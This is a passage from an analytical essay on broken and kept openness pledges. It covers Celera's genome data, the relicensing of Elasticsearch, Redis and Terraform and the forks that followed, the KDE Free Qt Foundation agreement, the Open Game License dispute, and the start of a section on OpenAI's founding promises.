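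Williams measured the loss against a world in which Celera's genes had always been in the public domain. Venter had promised Congress something very similar, so the study gives a rough estimate of how much was lost when the promise was broken. The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The company's arrival probably sped up the public project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and investors might not have paid for the work without expecting subscription revenue. Williams suggests that a government or charity could instead have paid Celera a lump sum to release the genes at once.

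### Companies that paid for publication

Merck, one of the world's largest drug companies, had already paid for that kind of openness. In 1994 Alan Williamson, a research executive there, worried that two companies, Human Genome Sciences and Incyte, would win broad patents on fragments of genes whose function they barely understood. A drug maker working on many genes might then need permission from several patent owners before starting.

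Merck therefore funded a university team in St. Louis to sequence gene fragments and put the sequences in GenBank within 48 hours. By August 1995 the team had released about 163,000 sequences, according to Maxson Jones and colleagues. Merck got no special access to this Gene Index. It made its money from drugs, which it could still patent, so it gained more from cheap, open sequence data than from owning some of it.

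In 1999 the Wellcome Trust and ten large drug companies formed the SNP Consortium, which applied the same idea to SNPs, places where one person's DNA differs from another's by a single letter. Drug companies wanted to know these variants because they can help explain why a medicine works for some patients and not others. Celera planned to build a business on them, and Venter had told Congress that it would find more than 3 million in its first three months of operation. The consortium's members were natural customers for a database of these variants. Instead, they shared the cost of finding variants and publishing them for everyone, including their competitors.

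Once Merck's sequences were in GenBank, the company could not take them back, even if its chief executive changed or its share price fell. GenBank exchanged data daily with databases in Europe and Japan, and anyone could keep a copy. Publication also affected patents, because an invention must be new. In Europe, no one could patent a sequence once it had been published. US law gave inventors a year after publication to apply, but a rival could not claim a sequence it had merely found in the database. Companies could still patent later discoveries, such as a drug that acted on the gene's protein.

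Merck kept its promise, and had at most 48 hours to change its mind about each sequence. Celera did not keep its promise of quarterly releases. In 2001 it narrowed its promise to publish the complete genome by restricting who could use the data and how. It lifted the last restrictions in 2005, when few customers were still willing to pay. Collins had been right about the insurance, because the public project made the genes Celera had sequenced freely available. If Congress had relied on Venter's promise in 1998 and cut the public project's budget, which Venter urged it not to do, Celera could have kept charging for much longer.

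## Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp: open-source software relicensed

Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp changed the license terms for later versions of programs they had already given away and that businesses depended on, whereas Celera restricted data it had not yet published. Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own documents and records. Redis, made by a company of the same name, is a database that keeps data in a computer's memory for speed. HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers and networks automatically.

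Between 2021 and 2024, all three companies replaced open-source licences with source-available ones, which let people read the code but restrict what they can do with it. Elastic and Redis had publicly said they would never do this.

### What the companies had said

In February 2018 Elastic announced that it would publish the code of X-Pack, a set of add-ons it had kept closed. The code would have a restrictive licence and sit in the same repositories as the open-source programs. In *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, assured users that "We will remain an open source company" and that code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence would keep that licence. In April the company went further, writing on a page about X-Pack that it had not changed the licence of any of its Apache code, "and we never will".

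Elastic seems to have understood that sentence as a promise about more than the code that existed in 2018. When it changed the licence in January 2021, it added a footnote to the page saying that "circumstances have changed", according to *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, a reply from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A lawyer could read the sentence as covering only the 2018 code, which still has its Apache licence. But that licence is irrevocable, so on this reading Elastic had promised nothing new.

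In August 2018 Redis, then called Redis Labs, restricted the sale of several add-on modules, and many people thought it had closed the core program too. To calm the row, the company promised that the core program, which had the permissive BSD licence, "will always remain BSD" (Redis, 2018). Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes online as antirez, said the same. Edge (2018) warned that day, in *Redis modules and the Commons Clause*, that the assurance "may not be ironclad", because an agreement signed by some contributors might let the company, or a later buyer, change the licence.

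HashiCorp gave its assurance less prominently, in the introduction to the contributor agreement that outside programmers had to sign. It described the agreement's purpose as being to "ensure that our projects remain licensed under Free and Open Source licenses". Edge (2023) noted in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* that by August 2023 HashiCorp had replaced "Free and Open Source" with "source code-available".

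### The new terms

| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old licence | Apache 2.0 | Mozilla Public License 2.0 | BSD |
| Change announced | 14 January 2021 | 10 August 2023 | 20 March 2024 |
| First versions affected | 7.11 | All later releases | 7.4 |
| New licence | Server Side Public License or Elastic License | Business Source License | Server Side Public License or Redis Source Available License |
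| Fork | OpenSearch | OpenTofu | Valkey |

The database company MongoDB wrote the Server Side Public License (SSPL). It requires a company that offers the licensed program to others as a service to publish its changes to the program and the software it uses to manage, monitor, back up and host the service. Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* called this a "simple requirement". For Amazon, it could mean publishing much of the software behind its cloud business. The SSPL therefore permits hosting, but on terms that a large cloud provider is unlikely to accept.

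The Redis Source Available License is more direct and forbids anyone from providing the software as a managed service. The Open Source Initiative recognises none of the licences the three companies adopted.

HashiCorp's *Business Source License* allows commercial use unless the user offers the program to others, hosted or built into a product, to compete with HashiCorp's paid versions. A competing product is one that people pay for and that "significantly overlaps" with HashiCorp's own. A group of Terraform users objected in a manifesto that they could not rely on this test, because HashiCorp might later release a product that made a customer a competitor, or might change how it interprets "competitive".

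Redis addressed that worry in its announcement. If it later entered a market where another firm already sold a product built on Redis, that firm could keep using any version released before Redis's competing product, but would need a deal with Redis to use newer versions.

### Who was living off whose work

A cloud provider can run an open-source program on its own computers and charge customers for access without paying the developer. In 2018 Redis complained that cloud providers were earning hundreds of millions of dollars this way from code "they didn't develop". Redis (2024) said that most commercial sales of its software went through the largest providers.

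HashiCorp described the cloud providers as partners and complained instead about "other vendors" that used its work for their own commercial goals without contributing anything substantial. HashiCorp was spending tens of millions of dollars a year developing its open-source products.

Elastic's dispute with Amazon was partly over the Elasticsearch name. Banon took out a personal loan in 2011 to register it as a trademark, and in 2015 Amazon launched a product called Amazon Elasticsearch Service. In Elastic's *Amazon*, Banon complained that customers thought the two companies ran the service together, and that Amazon's chief technology officer had encouraged that belief in a tweet. Banon also believed that Amazon had distributed code that a third party had copied from Elastic's commercial product.

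These complaints don't explain the new licence very well. The Apache licence gave Amazon no right to Elastic's trademark or closed code, so Elastic could sue over either, and had already sued over the name. The Apache licence did allow Amazon to host the software, and the new terms were aimed at that.

Amazon rejected the suggestion that it had forced Elastic to relicense. It listed nine changes it had submitted to Elasticsearch, and more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the open-source search library that Elasticsearch is built on. An Amazon vice president wrote in 2019 that Elastic had mixed so much proprietary code into the project that customers could not tell which parts were open, according to VentureBeat's *Elastic CEO reflects on Amazon spat, license switch*.

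Other critics denied that there was any abuse to correct. Edge pointed out that permissive licences exist to let people use code this way, including for profit. DeVault (2021), in *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic*, was much angrier and wrote that Elastic had "cleared half a billion dollars last year". That figure must be revenue, since the company was still making losses.

Elastic and HashiCorp were right that outsiders wrote very little of Elasticsearch and Terraform, whatever else they contributed. In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) counted commits to each program's code and identified the contributors' employers. In the year before Elasticsearch changed its licence, only three regular contributors came from outside Elastic. They made 94 commits, against 6,477 by Elastic's staff. Terraform had two, who made 13 commits against 971 by HashiCorp's staff.

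Redis had a weaker case. In its last year under the BSD licence, twelve outsiders made 54% of the commits, while six employees made 28%. The employees added 80% of the new lines of code, but a few very large changes inflated that figure. The outsiders worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, so some of the cloud providers that Redis accused of living off its work were paying people to improve it.

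Foster sees investor pressure behind all these decisions and cites the researcher Dirk Riehle, who argues that a company tends to leave open source when its product has matured and it needs the community's goodwill less. A critic quoted by Data Center Knowledge called this the "rights ratchet business model", in which a company uses open source to create a market and then closes the product. All three companies had been operating for at least nine years when they changed their licences, which fits this explanation. The timing also fits the companies' own account, because a program has to become popular before anyone else wants to host it.

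### Why the companies were allowed to do it

Apache 2.0 and BSD let anyone, including the company that runs the project, put the code into a product with stricter terms, as long as they keep the required notices. IanKelling (2021), commenting on *Elastic promises "open"—delivers proprietary*, pointed out that Elastic could therefore have written its new code under a closed licence even if no outside contributor had signed an agreement with it. Elastic and Redis mainly needed to own the new code, most of which their employees wrote.

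HashiCorp had less freedom because the Mozilla licence is a weak copyleft licence that covers changes to the licensed files. HashiCorp needed outsiders' permission to close the code they had written. It had this permission through its contributor agreement, which granted it a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy, adapt, sublicense and distribute each contribution. Edge took this to mean that the company could put contributions under any terms it liked.

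Contributors often misunderstand what they give away when they sign a contributor license agreement. DeVault stressed that Elasticsearch's 1,573 contributors kept their copyright, but they had already given Elastic permission to release their work on other terms. DeVault advised contributors never to sign such an agreement. Redis, by contrast, made its agreement compulsory for all new contributions in 2024.

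Linux has no such agreements. Its copyright is spread among tens of thousands of people and companies, none of whom can change the licence for the rest. Edge also thought it mattered who receives the contributors' permission. A charity's founding purpose would probably be an obstacle if it tried to close its code. A trade association might find it slightly easier, and a company would face no legal obstacle.

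Riehle argued in *Two types of open source communities* that Elastic was within its rights, had been a commercial company from the start and had fooled nobody. Riehle saw a moral problem only if the company had made promises and broken them, and had not seen any such promises. A reader then posted Elastic's line ending "and we never will". Riehle conceded that this made Elastic look worse, though how much worse depended on whether the company had believed it at the time.

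A court might not have given the promises much more weight. If Ana Ruiz had built a hosting business on Redis after reading the 2018 post, she would have a better estoppel claim than most people in this history, because the promise was clear, had no end date and came with no warning against relying on it. But she could still run the last BSD version of Redis indefinitely, and the company had never promised to write another. A judge who asked what injustice needed correcting might decide that she had lost only improvements she was never owed.

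Elastic has since become more careful. Its February 2018 post, published eight months before the company went public, contained no legal warning. The 2021 post ends with a paragraph on forward-looking statements, and the first item listed is "the licensing of the company's code". The post also promises that Elastic's free features will stay free. A user who tried to enforce that promise would face the argument that defeated Pfizer and BioNTech.

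Riehle once proposed that software companies publish a formal pledge about their future licensing. The idea attracted little interest, and Riehle guessed that companies prefer not to make forward-looking statements.

### Old versions and new forks

None of the changes was retroactive. Redis told users they could keep every earlier release under the BSD licence indefinitely, and it planned to keep supplying critical security fixes for those releases until version 9.0. HashiCorp's competitors, by contrast, could no longer use its future bug fixes or security patches. Elastic applied the new licences to every branch it still maintained of Elasticsearch and its companion program, Kibana.

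The right to an old version quickly loses value without security fixes. A company that stores customer records in a database can't safely leave a known security hole open, and few users have the staff to repair one themselves. Most users needed someone else to take over the whole program.

Within about a week of Elastic announcing its license change, Amazon said it would fork Elasticsearch. It released the fork as OpenSearch in April 2021 and owned the project until September 2024, when it transferred ownership to the Linux Foundation, a trade association that hosts many open-source projects.

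Terraform's users first asked HashiCorp, in a manifesto, to restore an open-source licence and keep it "forever". Edge thought HashiCorp's shareholders might object to such a commitment, and doubted it would be secure if made, since a new owner might drop it. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had signed the manifesto by 25 August 2023, when the group gave up on HashiCorp and started OpenTofu at the Linux Foundation.

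Valkey, a fork of Redis, launched only eight days after Redis changed its license. By then Redis users had several alternatives, including an older fork called KeyDB, according to *The race to replace Redis* (Brockmeier, 2024).

Foster compared the regular contributors before and after each change. A regular contributor had made at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the other projects.

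| Original project | Regular outside contributors in the year before | After the change | Regular contributors to the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 3 | 2 in the first year | OpenSearch: 9 in the first year, 7 of them from Amazon |
| Terraform | 2 | 2 in the first year | OpenTofu: 31 in the first year, from 11 organisations |
| Redis | 12 | None in the first six months | Valkey: 29 in the first six months, from 10 companies |

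Redis lost all its regular outside programmers after it changed its license, while Elastic and HashiCorp had almost none to lose. A few of the Redis programmers made one to three more commits, probably to finish work they had started, and then stopped. Eighteen of Valkey's 29 regular contributors had worked on Redis before.

OpenTofu's contributors had to learn the program from scratch because none of them had contributed to Terraform. They kept the project going, with one company, Spacelift, supplying more than half of the new lines of code. OpenSearch had a little more experience, since nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in its last year as open source later worked on the fork. Five of the nine were Amazon employees, including one who had previously worked for Elastic.

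OpenSearch also depended heavily on one company, Amazon, so its users had moved from relying on one company to relying on another. In its first year, Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the new lines of code. By the year before the handover, their share had fallen to 63%, and the number of regular contributors from elsewhere had grown from two to six. One of those six, who worked at Aiven, wrote most of what the group added.

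Foster's counts leave out planning, support and documentation, and they can exaggerate minor work. Google's staff appear to have written 41% of Valkey's new lines, but most of those lines came from two formatting changes. Foster also had only six months of data on Redis and Valkey and could not measure how many users moved to any of the forks. The figures do show that a fork can survive its first year without the original programmers if companies pay new ones.

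### Did relicensing pay?

In August 2024, the analyst firm RedMonk examined four companies that had changed their licences and that published financial accounts: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which sells data-streaming software. It could not include Redis because the company was privately owned.

Revenue kept rising after the license changes, but no faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four companies was profitable.

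This is thin evidence. Confluent changed its licence before it went public, so there were no earlier figures to compare. The other three changed theirs in 2018, 2021 and 2023, under very different stock market conditions. RedMonk also disclosed that these three were its clients. The biggest problem is that nobody knows what would have happened under the old licences. Steady growth might mean that the change achieved nothing, or that it stopped Amazon and others from taking customers. At most, RedMonk's comparison rules out a large and obvious benefit.

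A much bigger study, *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026), examined 131 million public software projects and found that 83% had no licence. About 23,600 had switched between permissive and "restrictive" licences. The study is less relevant here because "restrictive" mainly means copyleft, which is still open source, and not licences like the SSPL. It also left out projects with several licences at once, so it would exclude Elasticsearch as it is now.

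The study is relevant to Elastic's and Redis's later return to open source, because both chose a copyleft licence. Its results varied by programming language. Projects written in C or C++, as Redis is, were about 23% less likely to become more active after moving from a copyleft to a permissive licence than after the reverse. Python projects tended to grow more under permissive licences. Across all languages, permissive licensing was linked to slightly more reuse of a project's code by others. The statistical models explained only 2% to 9% of the variation between projects, so they can't predict how any one project would fare.

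Copyleft projects also tended to keep their licences. Only about 8% had dropped copyleft by their latest version, compared with roughly a quarter of projects with weaker forms of it, such as the Mozilla licence. Jahanshahi and colleagues attribute this to conviction, but most such projects don't have shareholders to satisfy.

### Back to open source under the AGPL

On 29 August 2024 Elastic announced that it was adding the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) as a third licence users could choose for Elasticsearch and Kibana. Redis added the same licence in 2025, starting with Redis 8. The AGPL is a copyleft licence written for software used over a network. Anyone who modifies the program and lets others use it online must offer those users the modified code. Unlike the SSPL, it doesn't require a provider to release the code of the separate software that runs its hosting service.

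A cloud provider can therefore sell access to an AGPL program without paying the developer. Redis already knew this in 2018, when it moved its add-on modules away from the AGPL. Its first reason was that the licence "does not prevent cloud providers" from building services on the code, and its second was that some large companies forbid their programmers to use AGPL code. Elastic and Redis later broke their promises to get protection from cloud providers, then gave up much of that protection when they returned to the AGPL.

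Banon, who had stepped down as chief executive in 2022, denied that Elastic was correcting a mistake. He said the earlier licence change had been painful but "it worked", and that Elastic had expected it to cause a fork. He also said that Amazon was now fully invested in OpenSearch, that customers no longer confused it with Elasticsearch, and that the two companies were on good terms again.

Some of this is plausible. Once Amazon had its own program under a different name, it had little reason to go back to selling Elasticsearch, so Elastic risked less by allowing it. Celera had likewise opened its data when the restrictions no longer earned much. But Elastic and Amazon had settled their trademark dispute in February 2022, and Elastic waited another two and a half years to return to open source. If confusion over the name had been the main obstacle, it could have returned sooner.

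Peter Zaitsev, a founder of Percona, offered another explanation in ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source but can it regain the community's trust*, suggesting that Elastic was responding to OpenSearch's success. Foster's figures show that Elastic was not trying to win back programmers, since it had hardly any to lose. The fork could still have hurt Elastic by attracting customers who insisted on open source. Banon admitted that being able to use the term "open source" again would remove "any questions" people had, which suggests that some customers had been asking them.

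The evidence for outside pressure is better at Redis. The project had lost its regular outside contributors to Valkey, and DevClass' *One year ago Redis changed its license* reported that this affected it substantially. Sanfilippo (antirez), who had rejoined the company about five months before it returned to an open-source license, gave more weight to a debate among the staff. By his account, many employees had preferred the AGPL to the SSPL even before 2024, and the argument continued after they lost. He sided with them because he wanted a new feature to be open source, but he did not take credit for the decision.

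Sanfilippo's post doesn't mention Valkey, but it says that the SSPL had "failed to be accepted by the community". The clearest sign of that was that every regular outside contributor had left. The most likely explanation is that the staff already wanted the AGPL and the fork made their case easier to win.

A strong fork does not always lead a company to return to an open-source license. More companies backed OpenTofu than Valkey, but HashiCorp kept the Business Source License through the fork's first year, and its website still includes the ban on competing products. HashiCorp had no outside programmers to win back, and the firms behind OpenTofu were the kind of vendors it had wanted to exclude. IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp in 2024, so any decision to reopen Terraform would be IBM's.

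In 2026 users of Elasticsearch and Redis again have open-source versions, though on stricter terms than in 2018. The Apache and BSD licences let them build the code into a closed product and distribute it, which the AGPL does not. Users who want to do that have to take an old version or a fork. Banon ended the 2024 announcement with "Forever [heart] Open Source". Zaitsev wondered whether Elastic would change the licence again when it next suited the company, and the AGPL would not stop it from doing so for code it controls.

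Elastic and Redis withdrew their pledges, and the AGPL did not restore what they had promised. HashiCorp withdrew its weaker assurance to contributors.

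## Qt and the Open Game License: what limited the owners

Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp could change their software's licences because nobody outside the companies had any right over future versions. The owner of Qt, a toolkit for building software interfaces, gave an outside body such a right in 1998. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game Dungeons & Dragons, never did, but in January 2023 its customers made it abandon a new licence within about three weeks.

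### A licence held in reserve

Qt provides ready-made code for a program's windows, menus and buttons, and lets the same program run on Linux, Windows or a phone. The Norwegian company Trolltech developed it. In the 1990s, a community called KDE used Qt to build a free desktop for Linux, so its work depended on one company's product. According to The Qt Company, a later owner of Qt, KDE wanted to be sure it could keep using Qt even if Trolltech was bought or went bankrupt.

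In June 1998 Trolltech and KDE's legal association set up the KDE Free Qt Foundation in Norway. Qt's owner and KDE each appoint two of its four voting board members, and KDE says its members decide a tie. Trolltech's two founders still advise the board but cannot vote.

The foundation's power comes from how Qt makes money. Like MySQL, Qt has a free copyleft edition and a paid commercial licence. Writing on behalf of the owner in *New agreement with the KDE Free Qt Foundation*, Knoll (2016) said that the commercial business funds most of the development, while the free edition brings in users, feedback and contributions. If someone released Qt under a permissive licence such as BSD, few companies would need a commercial licence, and the owner would lose much of that income.

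The owner has already granted the foundation the right to do this. Under the KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015), the foundation holds a perpetual and irrevocable licence to publish every existing and future free edition of Qt under BSD terms. It has agreed not to use that licence unless one of four things happens:

- Twelve months pass without an important new release of the free edition.
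- Twelve months pass after the owner releases a version of Qt without a matching free one.
- Twelve months pass after the owner publishes unfinished code without putting it under the free licences.
- The board decides unanimously to use the licence.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the owner released a new version only to paying customers. If no free version had followed by 1 March 2028, the foundation could send a notice identifying the missing release and setting a deadline at least three months away. The owner could stop the process by publishing the free version before that deadline. Otherwise, the foundation could put Qt under the BSD licence in June 2028, 15 months after the paid release. The owner's two board members could block a unanimous decision, but they could not outvote KDE on sending the notice.

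The agreement also covers some ways the owner might try to avoid it. A token update does not reset the time limit, because an important release must include bug fixes, better performance and new functions. If the owner moves a feature out of Qt into another package, that package becomes part of Qt. Outside programmers sign a contributor agreement, as HashiCorp's did, but Qt's must let the company pass their code to the foundation on the same terms.

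Unlike Ana Ruiz, the foundation would not need to prove reliance, because it is a named party to a signed contract. The owner has accepted that money would not make up for a breach, and the foundation can ask a court in Oslo to order the owner to comply.

The foundation's licence under the contract covers free editions, code the owner has published and outsiders' contributions, but does not clearly cover new code that only paying customers have seen. If the owner withheld a new version, the foundation could punish the owner by giving away the older code, but might still not obtain the new version. A custodian for AI models would have a similar problem if it had the right to publish a model but no copy of it.

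### Three sales and a signature each time

Nokia bought Trolltech in 2008 and signed a new agreement the next year, according to the foundation's statutes (KDE Free Qt Foundation, 2013). In July 2012, two months before Nokia sold Qt, KDE (2012) announced that any buyer would inherit the obligation to keep releasing it. Digia, the Finnish company that bought Qt, signed a letter that September accepting the terms and a full agreement the following April. Digia later transferred Qt to The Qt Company, now Qt Group, which made the same commitment in 2015.

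The current agreement protects KDE without relying on each buyer's goodwill. It forbids Qt's owner to transfer the copyright in a way that would defeat the foundation's rights, unless the new owner signs the agreement first. It also keeps Nokia liable for any of its old obligations that later owners cannot fulfil. By contrast, the buyer of National Semiconductor's Ethernet patents replaced the seller's promise.

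The 2015 agreement also extended the protection to more operating systems. The previous one covered Linux desktops and Android, and Schmidt-Wischhöfer (2016), a KDE member of the board, reported that the new one added Windows, macOS, iOS and Windows phones. The owner may drop any of these four, but only if it also drops that system for paying customers and publishes the code specific to it under the BSD licence.

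### The 12-month delay

The agreement lets the owner release the free edition up to a year late, and in 2020 the owner began to do so. In January, *Changes to Qt offering* (Knoll, 2020) announced that only paying customers would get long-term-support releases, which supply bug fixes for an older version of Qt after newer versions have come out. Knoll said that mainly large companies needed these releases, and hoped the change would bring in money for development.

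On 8 April, Schmidt-Wischhöfer (2020) warned the KDE community in *Qt, Open Source and corona* that the company behind Qt was considering restricting all Qt releases to paying customers for the first 12 months. The company had told KDE about the plan, citing pressure on its short-term revenue from the pandemic. According to Schmidt-Wischhöfer, it would reconsider only if KDE made concessions elsewhere. The existing contract allowed the delay, though KDE had been trying to negotiate a stronger one that required immediate free releases.

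The company responded the next day that these discussions did "not reflect the views or plans of The Qt Company". In *Qt and Open Source*, Bruhin (2020) thought the company had most likely been bluffing to win concessions. Bruhin maintained a web browser built on Qt and could not leave its users without security updates for a year. The alternatives were to spend months replacing Qt's browser component, buy a licence on unsuitable terms, or give up the project.

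The company did not impose the wider restriction, if it ever meant to. Qt 6.0 and later versions were free from the start. The contract does little to explain this, because it would have allowed the delay. The risk of losing outside programmers probably restrained the company more. Schmidt-Wischhöfer wrote that the company knew a 12-month delay would in practice end their contributions.

The Qt Company went ahead with the restriction on long-term support. From 5 January 2021, it put fixes for Qt 5.15 into a repository that only paying customers could use (Turunen, 2021, *Commercial-only LTS phase starts*). Qt's browser component, which Bruhin's project needed, was an exception because it depended on other people's copyleft code. In March the company released Qt 5.15.3, the first update for paying customers only, with close to 250 bug fixes (The Qt Company, *Commercial LTS Qt 5.15.3 Released*).

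KDE's developers disagreed about whether the company had to release those fixes for free. One argued that the agreement did not specifically mention major versions, so the company could satisfy it by keeping Qt 6 open. Astals Cid (2022), in *Qt 5.15 LTS and KDE-Qt agreement*, answered that the clause covered every version of Qt, so 5.15.3 had to be free before 4 March 2022. The company made it free on 3 March (Sundqvist, 2022, *Qt 5.15.3 Opensource released*). Phoronix's *Qt 5.15.6 LTS Open-Source Version Released* reported that a later update also became free one day short of a year. No court has interpreted the clause, but the company's timing suggests that it reads it much as Astals Cid does.

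The delay caused problems for both sides. KDE had to put together its own collection of fixes for Qt 5.15 so that users of the free version would not have to wait, and the company lost some expert help. In *Commercial-only LTS phase starts*, Macieira (2021), an Intel engineer who maintained parts of Qt, turned down access to the closed repository. Macieira would no longer review fixes for the old version and would close any bug report that did not also apply to Qt 6.0.

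### "Perpetual" without "irrevocable"

In Dungeons & Dragons, players take the parts of heroes in a story that one of them directs. In 2000 the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, released the Open Game License (OGL), which let anyone use much of the game's rules text to write and sell adventures, and even rival games, without paying a royalty. Wizards expected other companies' products to attract new players, who would then buy its own books, according to Fordham IPLJ's *The Closing Game License* (2023).

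The Open Game License was less generous than it looked. The digital-rights group EFF (2023) pointed out that US copyright does not protect the rules of a game, only the creative way an author describes them. Publishers could already use the rules without the licence, and by accepting it they gave up other rights, such as the right to advertise a product as compatible with Dungeons & Dragons. In return, they knew what they could publish without Wizards suing them.

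Version 1.0a, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Open Game License v1.0a*, grants a "perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive license". It ends automatically if a user breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within 30 days. It contains no other termination provision, but also no statement that it is irrevocable.

EFF explained the difference between a perpetual licence and an irrevocable one with the game's invisibility spell, which may last an hour but can be ended sooner by the wizard who cast it. Similarly, a perpetual licence has no time limit, but whoever granted it might still be able to end it at any moment. If the licence is irrevocable, a publisher with a warehouse full of books can keep selling and reprinting them as long as it follows the terms. If the licence is only perpetual, the publisher may have to go to court to find out whether it can.

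A publisher already using the licence would have a good chance of winning if Wizards tried to revoke it. EFF first thought that Wizards could revoke the licence, but changed its mind after reading the company's past statements, which treated the licence as a contract with obligations on both sides. Under the law of Washington State, where Wizards is based, a company can withdraw such an offer only from people who have not yet accepted it. *Can They Do That?* (Property, intangible, 2023), by a lawyer who works on open-source licences, added that people who made their living under the licence could also argue promissory estoppel. English law is less clear. *Dungeons, Dragons, and the Perils of Intellectual Property Licensing*, by the law firm CMS, cites a 2010 ruling that "perpetual" can mean never-ending or without a fixed end date, and a licence of the second kind can be terminated.

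Wizards of the Coast tried to avoid the question of revocation by relying on another clause, which lets people use "any authorized version" of the licence for material released under any other version. The company's *FAQ* (2004) presented this clause as a protection for users, who could keep the old terms if they disliked new ones. According to the FAQ, Wizards therefore had no reason to make an unpopular change, "because the community would just ignore the change anyway". In 2023 the company planned to declare that the old version was no longer authorized.

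### The draft of January 2023

On 5 January 2023 the news site Gizmodo published details of a leaked draft of version 1.1. The draft called version 1.0a "no longer an authorized license agreement", and anyone who wanted to sell new work based on the rules from 13 January would have to accept the new terms. According to Gizmodo Australia, these included:

- a royalty of 25% on a publisher's yearly revenue above $750,000, or 20% for money raised on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter
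- registration of every product offered for sale
- a permanent right for Wizards to use anything that publishers created under the licence, for any purpose and without paying
- a right for Wizards to change or end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

A publisher with sales of $1 million would have owed up to $62,500, even if it made a loss. Wizards thought fewer than 20 companies earned enough to pay. It had already offered some publishers private deals with a 15% royalty, according to Kotaku Australia.

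Wizards wanted to keep its material out of hateful products and blockchain games, and to stop large companies from profiting from a licence meant for fans. It wrote in the draft that the old licence "wasn't intended to subsidise major competitors". But Wizards had known in 2000 that competitors could use it. Ryan Dancey, who helped write the original, told Gizmodo that the executives involved all intended it to be perpetual and that it contained no mechanism for "deauthorization".

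More than 77,000 people signed an open letter against the draft, according to Michigan Public's *Fans said the future of 'Dungeons & Dragons' was at risk* (2023). Fans also urged one another to cancel their subscriptions to D&D Beyond, the game's online service, and Fordham IPLJ reported that the cancellations crashed the website. The service had more than 12 million registered users (Axios, *Fan revolt rocks Dungeons & Dragons scene*, 2023), but Wizards did not publish how many people cancelled. Sources inside the company told Gizmodo that it responded mainly because of the immediate loss of money.

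Rivals gained from the dispute. Kobold Press said its sales quadrupled in January, and Goodman Games had its best month since 2003. Paizo, which publishes the competing game Pathfinder, announced a new licence that no single company would control. About 1,500 publishers and creators supported it within weeks.

Wizards retreated in stages. On 13 January it dropped the royalty and its claim to other people's work, and promised that products already released under version 1.0a would be unaffected (D&D Beyond's *An Update on the Open Game License (OGL)*). It did not promise that publishers could use the old licence for new products. The following week it asked for comments on another draft, version 1.2, which it described as irrevocable.

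Of the more than 15,000 people who answered the survey, 89% were dissatisfied with the plan to withdraw authorization from version 1.0a. On 27 January, a week before the survey was due to close, Brink, the game's executive producer, announced in *OGL 1.0a & Creative Commons* that Wizards would leave version 1.0a untouched. Wizards also released the whole reference document for the current rules under a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that the company could not change or revoke. Brink called this a "one-way door" and wrote that users no longer had to take the company's word for it.

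Wizards can no longer withdraw the rules it released, known as version 5.1, but it did not commit itself to opening the rules of a future edition. It also did not add "irrevocable" to version 1.0a of the Open Game License or concede that it had lacked the power to withdraw authorization, so publishers who still use that licence face the same legal uncertainty as before.

### A contract clause and a customer revolt

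The fans' revolt worked much faster than the Qt agreement could have. Wizards gave in 22 days after the leak, while the foundation would have to wait at least 15 months after a missed release before it could publish Qt under the BSD licence. The fans also ended up with a better licence than the one they set out to defend. Under the Qt agreement, free users got only what it required, on almost the last permitted day. A shorter deadline would have served them better, and KDE had asked for one.

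But each revolt takes more effort than maintaining the foundation. Players gave up a service they liked, and publishers rushed to write new games or move to other licences. Even after the first concessions, Griffin Macaulay, one of the creators, worried that Wizards "could just change this in two weeks". The foundation needs a few board members and occasional legal advice, and its agreement remains in force when nobody is paying attention. The fans were also lucky that the new licence leaked. Gizmodo's source said that Wizards had planned to publish the final version on 4 January, which would have left publishers seven business days to accept it.

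A user revolt would probably fail if the product had fewer devoted users or was harder to leave. Players could cancel a subscription in an evening and still meet to play with the books they owned. A company that runs its servers with Terraform cannot stop using it so easily, and HashiCorp kept its new licence despite its users' manifesto.

The Qt agreement needs one lasting, organised user rather than a large number of users. The owner may end the agreement if KDE disappears, stops using Qt or goes two years without releasing its main software. KDE could also offer Trolltech something in 1998, because a free desktop built on Qt would bring the company users and programmers. A small group of customers might not get such a contract unless the owner wanted to reassure them.

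The penalty must also harm the owner enough to deter it. Releasing Qt under a BSD licence would harm its owner because companies pay to avoid the copyleft terms. The same penalty would not have deterred Redis, whose program already had a BSD licence. A custodian for Redis would have needed a different right, such as a claim to the new code.

Qt's successive owners have kept their pledge. Long-term-support users now face a year's delay, but the agreement allows it. Wizards of the Coast also kept its pledge, but only after drafting a plan to withdraw it.

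## OpenAI: from a promise to publish to a court case

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit that would own its technology outright, whereas the KDE Free Qt Foundation is a small non-profit with contractual rights over a company's software. OpenAI's founding document also mentioned open-sourcing its technology. This should have made its promises harder to abandon. Unlike the pump maker Halden, OpenAI was a charity, and one of its largest donors spent more than two years in court trying to hold it to its original purpose.

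### What the founders wrote

In its launch announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, including their code, and promised that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". Fortune (2015) quoted both statements that day, and the wording matches OpenAI's current page.

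Only the statement about patents commits the organisation itself. A manager can encourage researchers to publish and still keep a particular result secret. The announcement gave no terms for sharing the patents and did not mention trained models.

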